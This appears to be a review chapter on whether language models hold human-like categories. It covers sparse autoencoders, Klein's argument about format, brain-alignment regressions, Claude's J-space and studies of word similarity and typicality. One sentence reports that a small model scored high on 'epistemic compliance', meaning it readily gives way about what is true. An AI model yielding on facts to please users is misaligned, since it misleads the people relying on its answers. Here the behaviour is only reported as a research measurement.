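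These results are good evidence that some of a model's categories don't depend on the vocabulary of one language. They make it less plausible that the model produces fluent text only through habits tied to particular words. However, people wrote the English, French and Chinese text, and they wrote about the same world, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the shared categories come from human writing or from the world it describes. A feature that the model uses in every language tested can also cover a slightly different range of cases than "small" does.

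### Agreement between models and agreement with people

The Platonic results mostly compare networks with other networks. Two networks could agree on a category that no person has, so their agreement alone would not be evidence against the sceptic. Pierucci and colleagues explicitly separate the question of whether models share a representation from the question of whether people can interpret it. Suppose that two networks learn from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors that responds to chemicals differently than a human nose does. They might group gases in the same way, and people might have no word for the groups and no intuitive sense of them.

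Researchers also have no consensus on what the models would be converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. It could be a model of reality, but the networks have more in common than the world they represent. All the vision and language models in the 204 pairs were transformers, and some of the 17 vision models had learned from captions. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like systems and that successful designs have to suit the available hardware. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the models' shared design, one of the possible outcomes of the thought experiment about alien text.

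Unlike the electronic nose's input, a language model's input already reflects human distinctions. There is also some direct evidence from people's perception of colour. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models' representations closely resemble the distances people perceive. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gave roughly the same layout. Colour is a favourable case, though, because people's perception of it is well mapped and both text and photographs contain a lot of information about it. Convergence is evidence of human-like categories only when combined with comparisons with people, such as their category judgements or brain recordings.

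### Searching with human labels

Like probes, some other tools need labels chosen in advance, which is partly why Pierucci and colleagues object that researchers find familiar categories because they search for them. Network Dissection, for example, compares the units of a vision network with a fixed vocabulary of concepts such as objects, textures and colours. A method for finding "persona vectors" starts from a written description of a personality trait and uses it to prompt contrasting responses. Researchers can't use either method to find a category they haven't specified.

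This objection is convincing against the claim that models have only human categories, but much weaker against the claim that they have many. When researchers replace the model's representation of "Texas" with "California", the model answers "Sacramento", and the fact that they searched for "Texas" doesn't explain that change. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups of features before they measured the effects of interventions, so the results could have contradicted a bad label. The search may have missed other categories, but the "Texas" category is unlikely to be an artifact of it.

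Sparse autoencoders address part of the objection, because nobody has to specify what they should look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each of them a vector as long as the activation. For an activation *x*, it computes a strength *f* for every direction, where most strengths are zero and none is negative. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions in those proportions:

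x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both the dictionary and the way the network computes the strengths. In a standard version, it lowers the penalty

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes using many directions at once, and the researchers choose the number λ to set the strength of that penalty.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activation exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Using the third direction alone has the lower penalty because the strengths add up to 5 instead of 7. If activations along (0.6, 0.8) are common, training will therefore favour a dictionary that includes this direction, whether or not anyone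 has a word for what it represents.

Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), an early example of this work in the company's interpretability series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The replacement model behind the Dallas example is a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder. It also learns sparse features without labels, but by imitating the model's feedforward steps instead of rebuilding an activation.

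People or other language models afterwards describe the features using human labels. Lindsey and colleagues call their brief labels very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail. A feature labelled "birds" may have less typical activations that don't fit, in which case the label hides the kind of mismatch the sceptic is worried about. Researchers may also set aside the features that nobody can describe.

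The method also assumes that each category takes the form of a single direction. Pierucci and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found models that represent the days of the week as a circle and use it for calculations. A dictionary of single directions may split a shape like that into several features, none of which is the whole category. Pierucci and colleagues also cite Menon and colleagues, who found that a sparse autoencoder's features can correlate with recognizable properties of the input but have little effect on what the model computes. Those results depended considerably on how the researchers set up the autoencoder's training, so a different set-up might have produced a different list of categories for the same model.

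## What differences between transformers and brains imply

The sceptical argument begins with the premise that people's words are good evidence of their categories because people share a biology. The best reason to accept it probably comes from Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969), which points out that learning a word depends on two resemblances. A child who calls a new cup "blue" has to notice that the cup resembles things people have called blue, and the sound she makes has to resemble the sound they made. She needs some sense of resemblance before she can learn any words this way, so Quine thought that people must be born with one. If everyone is born with roughly the same one, a child who hears "blue" a few times can apply it to the same new objects as everyone else. A stranger's use of "blue" is then good evidence of how the stranger groups colours.

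On this account, the words are good evidence because people share a sense of similarity, and biology matters because it gave them that shared sense. The innate sense may also be only a starting point. The psychologist Susan Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, interprets Quine as claiming a discontinuity in which children first represent the world in a "perceptual quality space" and later form representations of a different kind.

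A transformer has one of Quine's two resemblances built in, the one between occurrences of a word, because it looks up the same vector every time a given token occurs. It has to learn the other, the resemblance between the things a word describes, by training on text, starting from random numbers. It has no inherited sense that blue things go together, but it sees the word "blue" in vastly more contexts than a child does. A difference in biology doesn't settle whether the sense of similarity it learns matches the one people have.

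### Comparing brains and transformers

A difference between a brain and a transformer supports the sceptic only if it changes which categories the system forms. One person might add seven and five on an abacus and another on their fingers, but both use the category *seven*.

| | Human brain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sound, sight and other senses | Tokens |
| Memory | A few items in mind at once, plus lasting memories of events | Direct access to all the earlier text it was given |
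| Loops | Activity that feeds back and can sustain itself | A fixed number of layers per token |
| Learning | Continues throughout life | Leaves the weights fixed once training ends |
| Body | Has a location and produces pleasure and pain | None |

The kind of input a model learns from can change the categories it represents. Language models track how many characters a line contains because this helps them predict where the line will break. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention this as an example of a model's routine processing in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. People don't normally count characters when they talk, so this category comes from learning language as printed text, but it is still easy to describe in English.

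Missing input can also leave a category poorly developed. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two common themes in the brain responses that language models explained badly: social and emotional intelligence, and physical common sense. The researchers then trained GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on more data about these themes, and its match with the brain recordings improved. The model's architecture hadn't changed, so at least part of the gap came from what the model had learned. Both sets of brain recordings used stories, and the gap may be different in current models.

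The sceptic's best example is probably that a language model has no body. It can learn about *itchy* or *within reach* only from what people write, and people may leave out much of what they know about such things because their readers have bodies too.

People can hold only about three or four items in working memory, so they have to condense a long conversation into a few points. A transformer can go back to the exact words, so it might have less use for a category like *her main complaint*, although having one ready would still save computation. Dehaene and Naccache also expect a transformer's sense of time to be very different from a person's, because earlier tokens are equally available however long ago they appeared.

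The lack of loops mainly limits how much a model can compute before it chooses a token. A model with 96 layers can perform 96 rounds of attention and feedforward steps, so it can't finish a procedure that needs 200 rounds in sequence in one pass. But it can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes, because each new token starts another pass through the layers. It might recognize a small prime in one pass and need written steps for a large one, while using the same category *prime* for both.

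Some researchers think these written steps resemble human reasoning. De Varda and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a model's written reasoning predicted how long people took on the same tasks. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that this doesn't show that models and people work in the same way. A hard problem could take people more time and models more tokens for different reasons.

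A person who trains as a wine taster keeps the new categories they learn. A chat model can use a definition that a user gives it, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. This difference limits how a model's categories can change after training, but gives little evidence about which categories it has when training ends.

### Klein's argument about format

The philosopher Colin Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers lack a kind of computation that human language needs. His argument is about format, meaning how a system organizes information, whatever the information is about. A set has no order. A list puts its items in a single order. A tree has more structure than a list, because its branches group some items together and then group those groups. Klein calls formats with more structure than a list "supralinear". His argument goes roughly like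 this:

1. People need supralinear formats, such as trees, to process language.
2. In the transformers behind chat systems, later words can't change the vectors at earlier positions.
3. Building a tree requires connecting later words to earlier structure.
4. So these transformers have a list-like format at most, and they don't process language as people do.

For the first step, Klein relies on a large body of cognitive science, including Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument that models producing sentences word by word can't capture syntax. He illustrates the other steps with "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Both sentences begin with the same two words, so the model computes the same vectors for those words, and it can't correct the vector at "fish" when it reaches "giant".

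But the model doesn't need to correct its earlier vector for "fish". Attention at "giant" can use that vector, and the model can record at the later position that "fish" was a noun. Klein accepts that a tree could be stored this way if each position can hold the whole structure up to that point. He doubts that transformers do this, because each position would have to support arbitrarily complex structures.

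An activation has enough bits to store a grammatical tree for a sentence of ordinary length. There are 1,767,263,190 ways to join 20 words into a tree by repeatedly pairing neighbouring parts, so specifying one takes about 31 bits. Giving each of the 20 words and 19 joints one of 32 grammatical labels takes another 195 bits. The total of about 226 bits is a tiny fraction of the 65,536 bits in the earlier example of an activation. This capacity doesn't show that training produces a mechanism that builds and uses such trees. Experiments on verb agreement show that models can link a verb to a noun that isn't next to it. This requires more than a rule about neighbouring words but may not require a full tree.

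Klein also claims that these transformers ignore the order of earlier words unless they receive explicit information about position. This is true of a transformer with one layer, but not of one with several. In "cats eat fish", the first layer can add information about "cats" and "eat" to the vector at "fish". In "fish eat cats" it can't, because "fish" comes first. The second layer therefore receives different vectors for the two sentences, even without explicit information about position.

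Klein's own account of what transformers do is more speculative. It uses finite automata, simple machines that move from one state to another as they read symbols. Suppose a machine enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. On 0110 it goes through A, B, B and A. Working this out one symbol at a time takes four steps, but replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B simultaneously takes only one. Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that such shortcuts exist for a great many automata, and that transformers are well suited to learning them. Klein suggests that a language model calculates the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text. Many automata could have produced the same finite text, so the model's automaton needn't resemble whatever people use to produce language.

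Klein rejects the reverse argument, that because transformers do so well without structure, people need less of it than linguists thought. He thinks the evidence for structure in people is too strong, and that structured formats would help a brain save energy. He published the paper as an archived draft and isn't entirely happy with it, but he stands by the general argument.

Even if Klein is right, his conclusion is mostly about how models compute. He separates the format of a representation from its content, and he accepts that transformers must in some sense represent facts about linguistic structure. He compares people and language models to butterflies and hummingbirds, which evolved long tongues separately because both feed on nectar. A model could likewise sort words into nouns and verbs as people do, but by different means.

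### Predicting brain recordings from activations

Researchers have also compared language models with brains directly. In a typical brain-alignment study, people read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity, and the researchers then run the same text through a model. At each moment *t* this gives them an activation *x*ₜ and a signal *y*ₜ from one part of the brain. They look for a set of weights *w* that predicts the signal:

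ŷₜ = w·xₜ

They choose the weights that minimize

Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ|w|²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, because an activation has so many entries that the regression could otherwise fit random noise. The researchers then use the same weights to predict recordings they had set aside. The correlation between the predicted and actual signals is the model's brain score.

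Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model wouldn't get a score of 1. Many studies divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible. They might estimate the ceiling from how well one person's recordings predict another's. If a model scores 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, its normalized score is 0.5.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way. GPT-2 XL reached the ceiling on one of three datasets. Even transformers with random weights did surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the design itself might make a model's computations more brain-like.

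*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results. The 2021 study had assigned items to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, which makes a sentence's recording easier to predict from those of neighbouring sentences. To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language. It gives similar vectors to items close together in the same passage and unrelated vectors to items from different passages. With the random split, GPT-2 XL didn't do significantly better than this baseline on any of the three datasets. The baseline accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained on one dataset, more than 50% on another and nearly all of it on the third.

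When the researchers held out entire passages instead, the baseline's score dropped to zero, as it had to. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped but remained significantly higher than the baseline's, so the time effect can't fully explain its score. But word rate and position in the text did about as well as trained language models, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. That removes most of the support for the idea that the transformer design is inherently brain-like. Transformers also didn't consistently do better than recurrent networks, which do have loops. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid these problems.

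Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They trained a regression to predict brain activity from mBERT, a multilingual transformer, on eight parts of the story and tested it on the ninth. It predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages. But the correlations were tiny, never exceeding 0.038 when averaged over each of eight large brain systems, which is equivalent to explaining about 0.14% of the variation in the signal. Yang and colleagues didn't divide these scores by a noise ceiling.

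FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, matched brain activity as well as mBERT did or better. This weakens the claim that brains and transformers process context in the same way. It is more compatible with the claim that they share categories, since FastText's vectors mostly reflect which words people use in similar ways. However, the highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Any set of word vectors lined up with a recording also carries information about the speed of speech, so some of the match may have nothing to do with meaning.

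Hadidi and colleagues, however, found that FastText-style vectors did worse than language models on all three of their datasets. Differences in set-up might explain the different results. Yang and colleagues gave mBERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and note that the story is simple enough that context may add little. Context did contribute something, since mBERT's last layer helped to predict activity in 46 of 416 brain regions in a way that its initial word vectors didn't.

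Researchers also disagree about whether a model's layers match the order of processing in the brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that they do. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) finds that this match is stronger with larger models and longer contexts. Yang and colleagues found no orderly progression from early layers matching sensory regions to later layers matching higher ones, either in mBERT or in two models that predict the next word. But they used fMRI, which measures slow changes in blood flow and could miss differences in timing. A match in order would also be limited evidence that models and brains share a method, since any system that builds sentence meanings from word meanings has to do some steps before others.

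*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* compared models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters, using electrode recordings from epilepsy patients, and found that larger models predicted the recorded brain activity better. By contrast, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, checked apparent matches against strict controls, including random features and time-shifted model features, and none of the 146 final comparisons passed. But even before the controls, only 35 of the 414 prediction tests had a positive score. The analysis seems to have picked up little of the signal that other groups find, so its result isn't strong evidence against alignment.

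*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training models to predict brain activity badly while preserving their language modelling performance. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and syntax. This suggests that the information useful for predicting brain activity is also useful to the model, though it doesn't show that the brain and the model use it in the same way.

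Even a perfect brain score wouldn't rule out non-human categories in a model. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for whether a word names an animal and one for a distinction that no person makes. If a brain region responds only to animals, the regression will give weight to the first entry and almost none to the second, so the score will be as high as if the second entry didn't exist. Brain-alignment studies can show that a model has information related to what the brain represents, but they reveal almost nothing about what else the model represents.

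### Brain-like organization in Claude

A transformer might also be organized like a brain at a higher level, even if its parts are different. In a commentary on Anthropic's work on J-space, the part of a model's activations that is poised to be put into words, Dehaene and Naccache compare J-space with the global neuronal workspace, a theory of human consciousness they helped develop. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is specialized and automatic, but a small amount of information at a time becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and reasoning.

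Dehaene and Naccache think that J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shares several properties with the brain's global workspace. It holds only a small part of what the model represents, many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and the model uses it for flexible reasoning while routine processing continues elsewhere. J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, which they take as a hint that brains and AI systems may arrive at the same solution to the same problem.

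Other similarities are less certain. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly and in full or not at all. Follow-up analyses found that Claude's early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, and that J-space then quickly settles on one interpretation. J-space also seems to hold around six coherent ideas, somewhat more than human working memory. Asking the model to keep a concept in mind made it only moderately worse at arithmetic.

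Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting a test in which people need conscious access to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the contents of J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

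The model lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity, although its many layers and the text it generates may partly compensate. It also has no dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Dehaene and Naccache think that the missing neurons are largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, but that the lack of a body and lasting memories makes the model's representation of itself very different from a person's.

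J-space activations are also "spiky", with a few unusually strong values. Dehaene and Naccache believe human thought relies on discrete symbols, and they would expect spiky activations from a continuous system that imitates such symbols. This is evidence against Klein's view that transformers lack the formats of human thought, but it is weak because a system can have symbols without arranging them in trees.

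The commentary interprets Anthropic's results rather than independently replicating them. Its writers discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and some follow-up analyses addressed their questions. Having a similar workspace doesn't determine which categories go into it.

### Different hardware and the same hardware

Hardware does not determine categories, since some systems with different hardware have the same categories and some systems with the same hardware have different ones.

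Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2024 study by Karvonen of a language model trained only on chess games written as lists of moves, such as "1.e4 e5". Karvonen found that the model internally represented the 8×8 board and estimated the opponent's skill. It kept track of the position as a human player does, although it had never seen a chessboard. Chess is a favourable case, because the moves fully determine the position and predicting legal moves reliably requires knowing it. Still, the study shows that a transformer can form a human category without a human brain or senses.

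Russian speakers have the same kind of brain as English speakers, but they have two words for blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*. In 2007, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues reported in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* that Russian speakers were faster at telling two blues apart if one was *goluboy* and the other *siniy*. According to Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See*, English speakers didn't have this advantage, and Russian speakers lost it when they did a verbal task at the same time but not when they did a spatial one. So the words themselves seemed to help Russian speakers tell the colours apart.

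Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, tested this again with more trials per colour pair and found no advantage at that border, though Russian speakers were faster at the border between *goluboy* and green. They suggest that the original result may have come from slow responses to the darkest blues, which are harder to tell apart. The effect on speed is therefore in doubt, but the Russian speakers did switch more sharply from one category to the other than English speakers did between "light blue" and "dark blue". The border also moved when the researchers showed more light or more dark shades.

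Similar evidence comes from speakers of Berinmo, whose colour terms divide the spectrum differently from English ones. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which English and Berinmo speakers saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. Both groups did better when the two colours had different names in their own language.

Researchers can control the hardware more strictly in an artificial network. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares a version of a brain-like network trained with Russian colour labels to a version trained on perception alone. The shades of green all had the same label, and adding labels raised the average number of neurons that responded to more than one of them from about 6 to about 16. The number did not increase significantly for the blues, which had two different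 labels. So labels alone can change which things a network groups together, and a language model learns from the same labels that people use.

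## Whether models group things as people do

Researchers can compare a model's groupings with people's in two ways. They can ask the model how similar two things are, or which of three things doesn't belong, and check its answers against people's. They can also measure how close the model's activations for "robin", "penguin" and "bat" are to each other.

A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Its training text often states that bats are mammals, so it can repeat this even if its activations place "bat" next to "sparrow". The most useful studies therefore run both tests on the same model. If the similarity judgments in a model's output match the similarities among its activations, its words are good evidence of its categories. If they don't match, the sceptic's case is somewhat stronger, though how much stronger depends on the reason for the mismatch.

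### Spoken and internal similarity in the same model

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave two word-association tasks to eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the forced-choice task, a model receives a cue word, such as "dog", and picks the two most related words from a list of 16 other nouns. The vocabulary has 5,000 nouns, so after 313 rounds each cue has appeared with every other noun once. Two cues count as similar if the model tends to pick the same words for both. In the free-association task, the model receives only the cue and writes five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue.

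For internal similarity, they took the activations at each word in every layer and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers correlated the internal similarities with several other sets of similarities across 500,000 pairs of words.

| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with a model's activations |
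|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | .74 |
| The model's own forced choices | .43 |
| FastText word vectors | .20 |
| The model's own free associations | .18 |
| BERT, an older transformer | .11 |

With a correlation of .43, a model's choices explain about 18% of the variation in its internal similarities. That is more than general word statistics explain, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

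Some of that gap comes from the tasks. Forced choice matched the same activations more than twice as well as free association did. Free associations can be any word, so two cues with related meanings may share few answers. Forced choice is noisy too, because the 16 random nouns often include nothing closely related to a cue such as "dog", and the model still has to pick two. The average also covers every layer, and with prompts that focused on the word itself, the match was best about 30% of the way through the network.

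The table also shows that other models' activations predicted a model's internal similarities better than its own words did. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted these similarities for new words from the other models' activations, FastText and BERT, they explained 0.569 of the variance. Adding the model's own answers raised this only to 0.587, so most of what the answers reveal is common to many models.

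None of this shows that the unexplained part consists of hidden categories. Showing that would require finding a stable distinction in the activations that the model uses but that its choices never reflect. Schiekiera and colleagues measured only correlations, for common English nouns, and suggest interventions to test for a causal link.

How similar two things seem to a model, judging by its answers, can also depend on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from a model's lists of features and from its choices among three items. The estimates from feature lists captured 89% of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, while those from choices captured 69%. If two kinds of answer disagree, at most one can match the model's activations perfectly.

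Models with similar internal arrangements can also behave differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B arrange 21 emotions and found a rank correlation of 0.813. Yet Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20 on epistemic compliance, which is roughly how readily a model gives way about what is true. A difference in behaviour may therefore come from how a model uses its categories.

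### Ratings of 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested only models' outputs. They used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales are non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience the concept through a sense, such as smell, and five measure how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the hands. The researchers gave 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human raters had received.

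People disagree about these ratings too, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table counts the cases in which they found no credible evidence that a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than people's ratings are to each other's.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
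| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any successes on the sensory and motor scales. Its average ratings correlated with people's at .76 for touch and .66 for the hands and arms, compared with .93 for pleasantness. The paper's title is therefore too strong for the best model it tested.

The researchers also combined the scales in each domain and compared how people and models arrange the words. Agreement on the senses was only about 0.02 lower than on the non-sensorimotor scales for the two OpenAI models, but more than 0.2 lower for the two Google models. Agreement on actions was lower for all four models, by about 0.21 for the OpenAI models and more than 0.2 for the Google models. To explain the gap on actions, Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often in writing, or that learning about movements depends more on having a body.

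GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. If the images helped, the newer models should have improved most on the scales most related to vision. People's ratings of how easily they can imagine something correlate at .69 with their ratings of how much they experience it visually, while their taste ratings correlate with the visual ratings at only .01. Across the scales, the strength of the correlation with the visual ratings explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Visual training was also associated with better ratings for touch.

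But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its use of images, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details needed to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4. Images may therefore have helped GPT-4 without being necessary for results like these.

The wording of the questions limits the study too. When asked how much they experienced a concept through a sense or an action, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. Xu and colleagues argue that the models still answer from their own representations. But a model could have learned that people associate flowers with smell without itself using smell to group flowers. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because a model that can't predict people's ratings probably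 lacks some of the information behind them.

### Category boundaries and typical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' internal vectors reflect this *typicality* and follow human category boundaries. They tested 40-odd models, from older systems to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s. They needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

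To test whether the models' category boundaries match people's, the researchers sorted the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's centre. They compared these groups with human categories using a score that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. They report an average of about 0.55 across models, using each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters, so larger models didn't have an advantage.

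Shani and colleagues also report an average score of about 0.45 for the vectors in a model's input table, before any layer has processed them. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the scores for individual models and datasets never exceed 0.29 and are often below 0.1. Most of these scores are still above chance, but it is unclear how strong the agreement is at that stage.

To test typicality, the researchers measured how close each item's vector is to the vector for its category name. If a model represents typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most of the large models, closeness between vectors from the input table had a rank correlation below .2 with people's typicality ratings. Word2Vec, a much older method that learns one vector per word, scored between .35 and .44. The layers that best separated categories generally did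 worse on typicality than the input table.

However, a transformer's input table is an odd place to look for how typical an item is of its category. Llama's tokenizer splits the items into about 2.2 tokens on average, so many have no row of their own, and Shani and colleagues had to average the rows for each item's pieces. A model can combine the pieces into a single concept only in its later layers. For those layers, they used sentences such as "This is a robin", which don't call for information about how typical a bird a robin is. Typicality isn't visible in these vectors under this measure, but the model might still represent it elsewhere.

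### Compression and detail

Shani and colleagues also asked how categories balance compression against detail. Putting many things in one category saves information but loses the differences between them. Their measure adds the two costs, and a lower total is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here *N* is the number of items and *n*_c is the number in category *c*. Complexity is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The number β sets how much distortion matters, and the researchers set it to 1 for their main comparison.

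Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 4 and the salmon at 5. The penguin is next to the salmon because both swim.

| Categories | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

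For the second row, complexity is 2 − (3 × log₂ 3)/4, or 0.81. The centre of the three birds is 1.67, and their squared distances from it add up to 8.67. The salmon is alone in its group and adds nothing, so dividing by four gives a distortion of 2.17. Grouping the animals into birds and fish therefore scores worse than grouping them by whether they swim.

In the study, the groups computed from models' vectors always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people use less efficient categories that keep details useful for flexible reasoning.

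This conclusion is doubtful because k-means works by reducing distortion, so with the same number of groups it will almost always produce less distortion than categories people formed for other reasons. The distances also come from models' vectors, which may not match people's sense of similarity. If the penguin in the example were at 2, the division between birds and fish would have an L of 1.31 and the other division 2.25, and k-means would also separate birds from fish. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the algorithm that formed the groups than about whether the model relies on more compressed categories than people do.

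Models with a lower L also didn't perform reliably better. Across 13 models, the correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, was −.20 and not statistically significant.

### The odd one out

Several studies with more human-like results use a different task, in which someone sees three objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the human data consist of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The third object influences which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with it instead, since both are drinks.

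*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 4.7 million such choices collected from AI models. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers used each model's choices to describe every object with 66 numbers, or dimensions, that capture how similar it is to the others. The dimensions were interpretable and corresponded to activity in some brain regions, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models, which process more than text, matched people's choices more consistently.

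The 66 dimensions summarize a model's answers, so they are evidence about what the model says is similar. They might resemble the model's internal organization, but Du and colleagues would have to compare them with its activations to show that. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) also used answers, asking models to rate the similarity of pairs of natural objects. They then placed the objects on a map so that similar ones were close together. The map's axes corresponded closely to the main axes of human perception.

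*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used activations instead, mainly from Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from 2024. The researchers gave the model descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the matching word. The model produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.4% of the time with 24. The researchers then compared the model's activations for the descriptions with people's judgements.

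| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings of word pairs | .776 | .464 |
| Predicting people's odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Assigning objects to human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would correctly predict a third of people's odd-one-out choices, and differences between people limit any score to about 67.7%. The score from the model's activations was therefore a little over halfway from chance to that limit. Errors were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture. People had seen pictures of the objects, while the model had only descriptions, which may not have mentioned these properties.

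The activations also captured differences within categories, such as which animals are fast. The study used them to compute ratings for 52 pairs of a category and a feature. The correlation with people's ratings was above .5 for 48 of the pairs, with a median of .817. It was weakest for the age of clothing.

The descriptions may have made the tests easier for the language models. A description of a robin might call it a bird, so a model could categorize it correctly without having learned that robins are birds. FastText doesn't get this help because it is given only the word. The researchers also acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

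### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | What the models received | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Eight open models from 2023–2025 | Nouns in prompts and ordinary sentences | Answers and activations |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from 2023 | Words to rate | Answers |
| Shani and colleagues | Over 40 open models, mostly from 2024 or earlier | Words alone or in a short sentence | Input vectors and activations |
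| Du and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, from 2023 | Descriptions or pictures | Answers |
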